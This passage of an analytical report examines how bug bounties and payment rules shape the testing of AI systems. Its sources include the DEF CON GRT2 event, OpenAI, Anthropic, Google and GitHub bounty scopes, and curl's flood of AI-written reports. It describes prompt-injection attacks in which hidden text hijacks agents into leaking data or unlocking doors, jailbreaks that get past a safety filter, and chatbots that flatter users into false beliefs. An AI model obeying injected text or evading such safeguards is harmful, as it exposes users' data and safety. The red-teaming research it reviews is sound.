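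Testers who want to learn do not necessarily invent original attacks. Eighteen interviewees learned by reading other people's published reports, and four said that hunters can reproduce a published flaw at other companies. When choosing a programme, respondents gave more weight to already knowing its technology (0.113) than to the chance to learn an unfamiliar one (0.064). Fifteen interviewees preferred familiar technology, mainly because they could find flaws in it more easily. This makes sense for people who earn nothing from a failed search, but it steers them towards methods they already know.

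### Slow replies and disputed decisions

The hunters complained most about how companies handled their reports. Slow or missing replies had the highest weight among the challenges, at 0.130, followed by disappointing decisions, at 0.120. The difficulty of finding flaws in a secure product had a weight of 0.064. By the same formula, a respondent had about a 67% chance of rating slow or missing replies as a bigger problem than the difficulty of finding flaws.

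Hunters disagreed about whether the delay that mattered was in getting a first reply, a severity rating, a payment or a fix. Four interviewees said they could accept a late payment if the company kept them informed. Keeping hunters informed would cost a programme much less than raising rewards.

Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company about a report, usually over whether the flaw was valid, how severe it was or whether it was a duplicate. Five suspected that companies sometimes tricked hunters to avoid paying. Nine thought a reward should match the severity of the flaw, while seven thought it should reflect the hunter's effort. A programme cannot fully satisfy both groups, because a severe flaw may take ten minutes to find and a minor one may take a month.

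Companies that treat testers poorly can learn less from them. Two interviewees said they might keep quiet about a possible flaw to avoid an argument over scope. Another said that frustration with a programme made exploiting a flaw more attractive. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but a company's records don't show when a tester has kept quiet, so interviews are one of the few ways to find out.

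The survey also shows that people easily overlook a condition they take for granted. Only four of the 56 hunters listed legal protection, a company's promise not to sue testers who follow its rules, as a benefit. When the researchers named it, it ranked fourth. Six interviewees said they would not consider a programme without it.

Irregular pay was another source of stress. Nine interviewees said they were unsure when, or whether, they would earn anything, and one said weeks without a find were "kind of depressing". Five said this uncertainty kept them from hunting full time. Four kept a full-time job for financial stability, so their employers in effect supported their unpaid searches.

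### Why people attack language models

Money was much less prominent in early interviews about attacks on chatbots. For *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each one to suggest others. The group included security specialists, a game designer, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm.

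Inie and colleagues concluded that curiosity and fun were the main motives, along with some concern about the harm language models might do. They mostly avoided counting how many people gave each answer, because they wanted to map the range of motives. Their list of topics from the interviews also includes commercial incentives, popularity and professional interest.

The study's timing and recruitment favoured testers motivated by curiosity. Formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time, so few people could have made a living from this work. The researchers also looked for people who were already posting their attacks in public, which someone who would attack a chatbot only for a fee had little reason to do. The study is good evidence that people will do this work without pay, but it can't show how many others would join, or what they would find, if someone paid them.

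These early red-teamers built on one another's prompts and were careful about credit. One, who had written a popular collection of jailbreaks, insisted that most of the examples were other people's work. Competition for rewards does not end such sharing. Of the 24 bounty hunters whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that hunters often share information, even though usually only one person gets paid for a flaw. Testers may still hold back their best ideas until they have been paid, because someone who publishes a half-working method may lose the reward to whoever completes it.

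Academics gave a different mix of reasons. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks on language models. They ranked candidates by how often others downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students and only three worked in industry.

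Some testers became interested after seeing strangers share jailbreaks online. One had read conversations on Reddit in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Others wanted to solve a technical problem, check whether models complied with the European Union's AI Act, or fix the weaknesses that red-teaming exposes.

Some testers started with a contest. One entered a 2024 red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and went on to larger research projects. A short contest can therefore lead to work that continues after the prizes are awarded, although this example does not show how often that happens.

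The same person had little enthusiasm for rewriting prompts, which he felt contributed little to the technology, and preferred to improve how models are trained. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues link such preferences to machine-learning research values such as novelty and performance. Those values could encourage testers to invent new attacks, but they give testers less reason to adapt last year's attacks to this year's models, routine work that also helps keep tests current.

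### Working conditions and psychological strain

Some outside experts receive neither a salary nor a bounty. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that AI companies may reward them with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model. OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. These non-cash rewards suit people who have another income, so they may narrow the range of experts who can afford to help.

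The essay also describes how the work can harm red-teamers. A red-teamer may have to imagine being a harasser or a sex trafficker, invent a plan that such a person might follow, and then read the model's response. One red-teamer said, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." People who repeatedly act against their own values, even in pretence, may feel guilt or think worse of themselves, which psychologists call moral injury.

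Gillespie and colleagues say that little research has measured the psychological effects of red-teaming. They did not interview red-teamers for the essay and rely mainly on research on content moderators, who remove violent or abusive posts from social media. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. This is good reason to expect harm among red-teamers who work on similar material, though the rate may differ. Testers who work on harmless material, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a discount code, face little of this risk.

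Pay can add to the strain if rewards rise with the harm in a model's output, because testers then earn more by seeking out worse material. Organisers can protect testers by giving warnings, encouraging breaks and letting them choose topics they can tolerate. But if all testers can opt out of the most disturbing topics, those topics might go untested. Organisers would then have to recruit and support people with suitable training, because a higher reward alone might attract people who need the money and underestimate the risk.

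Employees sometimes have access to counselling, though insecure jobs or strict performance targets can discourage them from using it. Volunteers and crowdworkers depend on whatever support the organiser provides. The organisers of the 2023 red-teaming event at DEF CON had therapists on call, but nobody consulted them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove nobody needed help, since stigma or lack of awareness can also keep people away.

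They suggest that support from other testers may be one of the most effective protections. Non-disclosure agreements, which forbid testers to discuss their work, can make that support harder to get. These agreements could also cut testers off from the published reports and shared methods that bounty hunters value for learning.

### Professional and incidental testers

These answers help to check the explanation that *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) proposes for the effect of Google's higher rewards. The paper distinguishes professionals, for whom the work is a major source of income, from incidental researchers, who report flaws as a hobby or by chance. Wang and colleagues thought that most participants were incidental, but they inferred the two types from how many flaws people reported, without asking about their motives.

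The survey by Akgul and colleagues suggests that many hunters belong to neither group. More than half of the 159 respondents spent less than ten hours a week on bounties. Of the 115 who reported their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more. These part-timers still searched for flaws deliberately. They compared programmes, studied published reports and, as a group, ranked money first.

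The part-timers in this middle group matter to an organiser deciding how much to pay. A higher reward may not persuade a part-timer to give up her job, but it could change which programme gets her ten hours of testing. The hobbyists whom Inie and colleagues interviewed also searched on purpose, often for fun. They might ignore a small increase in pay but respond to an interesting new target. They would also lose the most if payment crowded out their interest in the work, though experiments give only weak support for that effect.

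Interviews with 25 software testers and independent hackers suggest that both groups look for flaws in similar ways, and that hackers' results differ mainly because they have more varied experience and know more about security. If so, a company could narrow the gap by training its own testers, without changing how it pays them.

### Stated motives and actual findings

All of these studies questioned people who were already active. Someone who tried bounty hunting for a month, earned nothing and gave up was unlikely to be in a hunters' Slack channel or to have a public report. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to take part but could not. The ranking of complaints may therefore understate what drives beginners away, such as the difficulty of finding a first flaw. Most of the sample were also men under 30, as are most bounty hunters.

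People can also be wrong about why they do things, or give the answer that sounds best. A red-teamer may be more comfortable telling a researcher that she is curious than that she needs the money. Akgul and colleagues warn that hunters may have exaggerated their success, and the $20 gift card for interviewees may have appealed most to those who earned little from bounties.

Even an accurate account of a tester's motives does not show how money affects what they find, because a tester who cares less about money may respond to it more. Suppose one of the bookshop's testers says she works mainly for money, but she already spends every free evening on the assistant. Doubling the bounty for leaked discount codes may not change what she does. Another tester says he works mainly out of curiosity, and he enjoys exploring the refund system and the discount codes equally. The larger bounty could easily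 draw him to the codes, and the shop might never hear about a flaw in its refunds.

Researchers could survey testers about their motives, randomly vary the rewards for different targets, and record where each person searches and what they find. If testers who rank curiosity first changed targets as readily as those who rank money first, organisers could not use stated motives to predict how testers would respond to pay.

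## How payment rules narrow what gets tested

A bounty can unintentionally leave part of a system untested. Organisers write payment rules before they know what testers will find, so they offer money for results they can check. Testers soon learn which results pay. A two-day bounty at DEF CON in August 2024 is an unusually clear example because its organisers changed the rules partway through and later described what happened.

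### Three sets of rules in two days

The Generative Red Team 2 event invited hackers to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A separate model, WildGuard, screened requests and replies for harm. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

To earn a bounty, a participant had to show that OLMo's behaviour contradicted its model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately written claims that no model could live up to, but the judges wanted evidence that failures were common across a whole category of requests. One bad answer could not disprove a claim, because every language model gives some. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, a notice to participants from the group that hosted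 the event, points out that if a model behaves properly 99% of the time, a tester needs only about 100 attempts to catch it misbehaving.

Many of the hackers came from software security, where one working attack proves a flaw. The judges sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they gave a single example of a known kind of failure. After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the main bounty tenfold, to $500, and added a $50 bounty for a single prompt that made OLMo contradict its model card. They judged all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. By the end of the first day, they had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks.

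| Kind of report | Opening rules | With the $50 tier | From the second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model card needs changing | $50 | $500 | $500 |
| One bad answer, without a jailbreak | Nothing | $50 | $50 |
| One bad answer, with a jailbreak | Nothing | $50 | Nothing |

The $50 tier attracted jailbreaks because a participant with one working trick could produce many prompts from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this response when people are paid for whatever is easiest to count. McGregor and colleagues still considered the small bounties important because they gave beginners a sense of progress. They recommend that organisers pay for single examples but limit the number.

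A cap on small bounties might have worked better than excluding jailbreaks from them. If each person could claim at most three, someone mass-producing jailbreaks would have earned no more than $150, and someone with an unfamiliar jailbreak but no time to gather more evidence could still have been paid for reporting it. The event did uncover jailbreaks that OLMo's safety staff had not accounted for. The organisers did not try a cap, so its effect is a guess.

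### The security engineer and the policy researcher

One participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the security engineer, began with single jailbreak prompts. He was frustrated when the judges refused to accept them, encouraged by the $50 tier, and frustrated again when jailbreaks were excluded. After several discussions with the judges, he put together systematic evidence of ways around WildGuard. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work", and earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the event's payouts.

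McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without both the early $50 payments and the later, stricter rule. Their account is plausible, but it concerns one person, and he also had hours of free advice from the people judging him. An online bounty with the same two tiers but no advice might have a different result.

Under the new rules he gave better evidence, but his subject was still how to get past the filter, as it was for most other participants. According to the model card, OLMo supported all common uses of a language model, yet in the vast majority of reports, participants disputed the card's claims about filtering content. McGregor and colleagues attributed this to the audience, since people go to DEF CON to learn how to defeat controls.

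Many of the reports also reflected a single setting. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the event's software told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the reply, which made jailbreaks easier. The participants didn't know this, and at first neither did the judges. Dozens of successful jailbreaks could therefore have had the same cause and needed only one fix.

Another participant, whom the paper calls the policy researcher, tested something quite different, OLMo's legal advice. The model card could be read as saying that OLMo was suitable for giving it. When asked, OLMo readily gave legal advice, but it occasionally made errors or invented things. The organisers changed the card to rule out this use. The risk was real, since the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, already had two cases of lawyers filing briefs that cited invented precedents.

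Those cases involved no attacker, and nobody had to get around a safeguard. An expert in jailbreaks might never have thought to ask an ordinary legal question. The finding was limited, because the Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document that participants did not see, and a warning on a model card does not stop the model from answering. Even so, the policy researcher found a use that the organisers had forgotten to exclude, and paying more for jailbreaks would probably not have uncovered it.

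A more varied group of testers would also make judging harder. McGregor and colleagues think they were able to assess all 200 reports partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds. Reports about medicine or local customs may need judges who know those subjects. The paper suggests that a developer who cannot judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting it.

### What developers' bounties cover

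OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Under its published rules (OpenAI, 2026), it pays testers who show that a third party's text can hijack a user's AI agent and make it leak private data or do something harmful. The hijack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers, among other things, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways to evade account suspensions. Jailbreaks are out of scope. Other flaws may earn a reward case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", meaning specific fixes that OpenAI could make.

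The 50% rule excludes some dangerous attacks. Suppose hidden text in a book review hijacks 5% of the agents that read it. If 10,000 agents read the review, the attack will hijack about 500, but the person who found it earns nothing. An attack that works 60% of the time and reaches 100 agents would qualify for payment, although it would hijack only about 60.

One practical reason for such a rule is that rare failures are harder to reproduce and fix. If an attack worked half the time before a repair, five failed attempts in a row are good evidence that the repair worked, since an unrepaired system would produce them only about 3% of the time. If the attack worked 5% of the time, staff would need about 60 failed attempts in a row for similar confidence. But a computer can make those attempts, so OpenAI could lower the threshold without giving people much more to read.

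OpenAI runs private campaigns for jailbreaks involving particular harms. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions. The prompt had to work in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testers must apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement.

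The biology programme's scope changes with OpenAI's models. After 27 July it covered only GPT-5.6, which kept testers working on the newer model. But the programme's main condition for success is narrow. A tester who needs a different prompt for each question doesn't meet it, though OpenAI may give a smaller award for a partial win.

Testers in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also look for universal jailbreaks, which have to beat the constitutional classifiers described earlier. One round, announced in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, paid up to $25,000 for those that could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge.

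Anthropic also wants the programme to bring in reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public. This could help keep tests current, because a known method that still works is an urgent problem even though it isn't novel.

In its AI bounty, Google pays mainly for what an attack makes its products do, and it pays nothing for false statements or hate speech. The bounty also excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek. But Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* gives Google's examples of valid findings, which include a prompt injection that unlocks a smart lock and another that emails a summary of someone's messages to an attacker. Google apparently pays for the unlocked door or the stolen messages, not for the injection itself.

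The table applies the three sets of rules to four invented failures. The answers for Anthropic cover only its model safety bounty, and an organiser might interpret the rules differently.

| Failure | OpenAI's safety bounty | Anthropic's model safety bounty | Google's AI bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare: hidden text makes an agent leak a user's emails one time in 20 | No, because it works too seldom | No | Possibly, because private data leaks |
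| Diffuse: a chatbot gives slightly worse answers to people who write in a dialect | Case by case at best | No | Probably not |
| Slow: weeks of flattery strengthen a user's false belief | Case by case at best | No | Probably not |
| No single fault: a chatbot invents legal precedents | Case by case, if a specific fix exists | No | No |

The last three failures could affect ordinary users whom nobody is attacking. They are also hard to show in one short transcript, so they are a poor fit for a bounty that pays per flaw.

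### Developers' reasons for a narrow scope

OpenAI left model safety out of its first bug bounty, which opened in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company as saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". They needed a lot of specialist research, so OpenAI asked people to report them through a separate form. The 2026 safety bounty relaxed this position for agents, but its phrase "discrete remediation steps" reflects much of the original reasoning.

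Flaws in a chatbot's behavior can be harder to fix than ordinary security bugs. A software engineer can often repair a faulty permission check in an afternoon and confirm that the attack no longer works. If a chatbot flatters its users, the developer may have to retrain the model, which could make it worse at something else. It is also hard to judge how much one more example of flattery is worth. These difficulties are a reason to set payments carefully, but evidence of the problem can still be useful to the developer.

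Google likewise says that a bounty is the wrong format for problems with content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google asks people to use the feedback tools inside its products instead. Those tools are convenient for reporting a single bad answer, but they offer little to someone who would need a week to show that such answers are common.

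Google's earlier AI bounty also paid nothing for a harmful answer if the same information was already available online (Google, 2023), and OpenAI's safety bounty has a similar exclusion. This rule suits dangerous technical knowledge, because a model adds little risk by repeating what a search engine would find, but it suits personal harms less well. For example, a chatbot that gives extreme dieting advice to a teenager with an eating disorder may do harm even if the advice is on many websites.

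GitHub, which hosts software projects and offers AI tools for programmers, excludes some findings from its bounty based on who is responsible. *Raising the bar*, its 2026 post about the bounty, says that users decide which material to trust. If someone asks an AI tool to analyse a malicious project and hidden instructions in the project redirect the tool, GitHub generally treats the result as the user's responsibility. OpenAI may pay for a comparable attack on one of its own agents if the attack works often enough. Testers may therefore learn a lot about one company's agents and little about similar weaknesses in another's.

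A narrow scope need not leave a gap if the developer examines the excluded harms another way. But the developer may mistake a year of bounty reports for evidence about its whole system. For example, if a hundred people look for universal jailbreaks and find none, their work provides almost no evidence about bias.

### Paying for harms that show up as patterns

Twitter's 2021 bounty for its image-cropping algorithm paid people for finding bias. *Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* (Kenway, François and colleagues, 2022) discusses using bounties for such harms more broadly. The study was done for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against bias in AI. McGregor and colleagues cite it among works that support independent testing by outside communities.

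A bias takes more evidence to prove than a leaked password. Suppose an algorithm crops pictures of two people to show only one, and chooses the lighter-skinned person 55% of the time. In a test with 20 pictures, a typical result would be 11 to 9. A fair algorithm would favour the lighter-skinned person at least that often in about 41% of tests, so 20 pictures are too few to show the bias. With 1,000 pictures, a typical result would be 550 to 450, and a fair algorithm would favour the lighter-skinned person at least that often in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

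A flat bounty underpays testers for systematic evidence. If a leaked password and a proven bias both earn $500, it makes sense to look for passwords. The DEF CON organisers addressed this by paying ten times as much for systematic evidence as for one example. They also gave testers a complete record of their own attempts, which judges could check to see whether someone had left out cases in which the model behaved well.

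Better tools could make the same bounty more effective. Most of the DEF CON participants typed prompts into a web page because the alternative required writing code. The page didn't let them label each answer as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in the text of the report. McGregor and colleagues call a labelling tool the most powerful improvement they could make. It would reduce the hours needed to prove a pattern, which would affect a tester's choice in much the same way as a higher reward.

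An organiser can also set higher rewards for areas that few people examine. The bookshop might pay double for flaws in its refund system until it has received ten valid reports. This works only if somebody has noticed that refunds are neglected, and it may attract testers who know nothing about refunds. Google's AI bounty instead multiplies some rewards when a report is novel. In experiments by Rehse, Valet and Walter, novelty bonuses did not make novices' findings more novel. That result may not apply to Google's bounty, where a panel of reviewers decides the rewards and the testers may be far more experienced.

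The most direct remedy is to assign people to the neglected areas and pay them for their time, whether or not they find anything. This removes the financial risk of looking where flaws may be rare or hard to prove. The DEF CON event had $2,600 left over, which at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour would have paid specialists for 26 hours of work on legal, medical or financial advice.

Assigned testing covers only the areas someone has listed. The DEF CON organisers forgot to exclude legal advice, so they might also have forgotten to assign it. An open category, with judges willing to consider unexpected reports, would still be useful.

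### The cost of reading reports

An open category can quickly become a burden if most of the reports are worthless, as happened with curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its bounty began in 2019 and paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real security flaw, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, partly because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. Stenberg, who leads the project, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop at the end of January 2026.

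Three or four members of curl's security team worked on each report, for half an hour to three hours. If three people spend an hour each, confirming one flaw takes 20 hours of reading when 15% of reports are valid and 60 hours when 5% are. Curl's average reward in the bounty program's first five and a half years was $1,220, so 60 hours of skilled work could easily cost more than the bounty. Most of the team also had other jobs, and some might have had only three hours a week for curl.

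A simple calculation shows why a tester might send a report without checking it. Let v be the chance that a suspected flaw is real, R the reward, c the cost of checking, and f the tester's loss from a rejected report. Assume that checking is always accurate and that writing the report takes no time.

- Without checking, she expects vR − (1 − v)f.
- If she checks first and submits only a real flaw, she expects vR − c.

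Checking a suspected flaw pays only if (1 − v)f is greater than c. The bounty does not appear in this condition, so raising or lowering it does not by itself encourage testers to check. If only 5% of suspected flaws are real and checking one takes $38 worth of time, a rejected report would have to cost the tester more than $40. If rejection costs her nothing, she has no financial reason to check.

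The size of the reward affects whether a doubtful report is worth sending. A report with a 1% chance of earning $500 is worth $5 on average, which is too little for an afternoon's work but enough if an AI system can write the report in a minute.

Most remedies for invalid reports raise f or make unchecked reports ineligible. HackerOne lowers a tester's reputation score when a programme rejects her report. Stenberg found this a weak deterrent for newcomers, who could open another account the following week. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes his other attempts. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could simply open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

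Several people suggested that curl charge a refundable entry fee, which would be harder to evade. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work and a fee could keep out people who had found real flaws. A fee would also be hardest on testers with little money, who may notice problems that better-paid security specialists overlook.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

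Reports to curl fell sharply after the bounty ended. The project moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, which may explain part of the drop. The project returned to HackerOne in March 2026 but still paid nothing. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15% to 16% of them described real security flaws. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, and most were of high quality.

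Curl received more and better reports without paying for them, which is good evidence that a well-known project can attract outside testers without a bounty. But it is weak evidence that ending the bounty improved the reports, because AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they had noticed similar changes, though he called his poll unscientific.

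The earlier flood of reports is just as hard to blame on money alone. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had no significant increase in reports in the year that curl's rose sharply. Stenberg still suspected that the rewards were a large part of the reason, but he could not explain why curl was affected more than the other projects.

Good reports also take time to handle. In a later post, *The pressure*, Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one report a day and that he spent almost all his working time on them. The team had to confirm each flaw, fix it and publish an explanation. Only one flaw found in the last few years, in October 2023, was above medium severity. A programme that attracts hundreds of genuine but minor findings may leave its staff little time to look for a rare and serious one.

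Other programmes paused submissions. Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles* reports that HackerOne suspended new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards and paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. On 1 October 2026, Google paused reports of flaws in its open-source products. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* quotes Google's explanation that the vast majority of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepted reports about the supply chain, the tools and components from which software is built, so the pause shifted attention from product flaws to supply-chain flaws.

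### Proof requirements and GitHub's two pay scales

GitHub kept its bounty open but tightened the rules. It now requires a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve and rejects reports that only describe what might happen. It welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked the result. Minor findings that lead to an improvement earn branded merchandise instead of money.

Requiring proof avoids the problem with reputation scores, because an unchecked report is incomplete whichever account submits it. The requirement works best for flaws that a tester can demonstrate in a few steps, so it could narrow the scope of AI testing further. A transcript of one jailbreak is easy to produce and looks like proof, while a slow or diffuse harm may take hundreds of conversations to demonstrate. An organiser who wants both kinds of report would need a different standard of proof for each.

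In July, GitHub (2026) also split its programme into a public tier and an invitation-only tier, with new rates for reports from 27 July.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

Newcomers without an adequate record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions. This cap limits the burden one account can place on GitHub, while still letting a person with a single genuine finding report it. Someone could get around the cap by opening many accounts, but because each account allows only a few reports, this takes more effort than it would under a reputation score alone.

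The higher tier rewards testers who have already done well, which gives them a reason to study GitHub in depth. It also gives testers just below the threshold a reason to delay reporting serious flaws. Suppose a tester with six low-severity findings discovers another low-severity flaw and a high-severity one. If she reports both now, the high-severity flaw earns $5,000. If she reports only the low-severity flaw and waits for an invitation to the higher tier, the high-severity one could earn $20,000. While she waits, someone else might claim the reward, and GitHub's users may remain exposed. GitHub could reduce the temptation to wait by paying the difference on recent reports once a tester qualifies.

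The lower public rates may also affect who takes part. GitHub describes the public tier as a route into the private one, but a specialist with one unusual idea might never submit enough findings to qualify. Her first report would earn a quarter to a third of the private rate, even if no one else had reported anything like it.

### OpenAI's higher rewards

In November 2026, OpenAI instead raised the rewards in its security bounty, which covers software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. Testers earn more for a reliable demonstration, a well-written report and, through a five-level loyalty scheme, a good record.

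The increase did not apply to the safety bounty. Its top reward was $7,500 when it opened in March, the journalist Tom Quinn reported. A tester who could look for either kind of flaw would therefore have a strong reason to choose software security. The gap in rewards may reflect the damage that a serious software flaw can do, but it also affects how much OpenAI learns about harmful behaviour by its agents. A universal biology jailbreak earns $50,000, several times the safety bounty's top reward, so testers who are good at jailbreaks have reason to look for one first.

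Under the new scheme, OpenAI will set aside bonus money for short campaigns on newly launched features, which should draw testers to software that few people have examined. It could also reserve a pool of money solely for testing a neglected harm, such as bad medical advice. But that pool would help only if OpenAI also hired people who could tell bad medical advice from good, and their time might cost more than the bounties.

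## Testers who depend on the developer for pay and access

A company that pays for testing may not want to hear everything the testers find. If the bookshop plans to launch a new assistant on Monday, a tester who reports a serious flaw on Friday could delay the launch. Whether she reports it may depend on how she earns her money.

Bounty hunters are paid for the flaws they find, so they have a financial reason to report them and even to exaggerate them, while contractors depend on being hired again. Suppose a developer pays a contractor $8,000 to test each release, and she finds a flaw that would delay the launch if she reported it. If she thinks the delay would cut her chance of getting the next contract by ten percentage points, reporting the flaw would cost her $800 on average, before counting any later contracts. A bounty hunter might earn $500 for reporting the same flaw.

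The contractor may still report the flaw because she cares about the shop's customers or fears for her reputation if others discover it later. A manager who wants to find flaws will also rehire people who find them, and the shop could offer her a bonus of more than $800 for a serious finding. But a bounty gives a tester no financial reason to report that the refund system seems sound, or that she never tested it, and a developer needs that information too.

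Bounty hunters also depend on the developer, because the company that pays for a report usually decides whether it is valid. A hunter who hopes for invitations to private programmes has a reason not to dispute the company's decisions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this dependence comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had been required to hire and pay auditors, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to both the factory and the regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for filing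 false reports.

These safeguards did not work well. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for fine particles from boilers, and that 73% had readings just below it. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the factories exceeded the limit.

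The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the measurements and usually leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
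- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers checked a sample of factories under both systems. The table gives approximate results for eight air and water pollutants combined.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
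|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once also reported fewer readings within the limit under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

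Factories under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on factories slightly above the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

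### Which reforms mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. If a central fund paid the auditors but factories still chose them, lenient auditors would still get more work. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings.

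Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. But the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed. They also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. Paying AI testers more may likewise do little unless somebody checks their work.

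An AI developer that hires a testing firm has much the same power over it as a factory had over its auditor under Gujarat's old system. The developer chooses the firm, pays it and can decide not to hire it again. It may have more control over the results than the factory did, because Gujarat's auditors also reported to the regulator, while a contractor may report only to the developer.

Checking an AI tester's honesty is harder than checking an emissions reading. Repeating her attacks can expose an invented success but can't reveal a flaw she noticed and left out. To look for such omissions, an organiser could plant the same flaws for two randomly assigned groups of contractors, one that the developer hires and pays and one that a central fund assigns and pays. If the developer's contractors reported fewer of the planted flaws, dependence on the developer would be a likely reason.

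Random assignment would also be harder to arrange. Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms, while only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and they may need weeks to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to the same client for longer than a year when the work is complex.

The Gujarat results concern auditors' honesty, not their creativity. An auditor can accurately measure the eight pollutants on a list without looking for a ninth. Based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for accuracy might even discourage exploration.

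### Nondisclosure agreements and disputed reports

Some bounties, such as OpenAI's for biology, require testers to sign a nondisclosure agreement. If the company rejects a report as invalid or out of scope and refuses to pay, a strict agreement may prevent the tester from asking other experts to judge the report, as she could if she were free to publish. She may then be able to appeal only to the company itself.

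These agreements can also keep the public from learning which harms a bounty left out, if they bar testers from discussing it. Independent validators, as in the ZEW proposal, could settle disputes over individual reports without making dangerous details public. But they couldn't fix gaps in the bounty's scope unless the developer also let them accept reports of harms that the rules exclude.

### Account bans and legal risk

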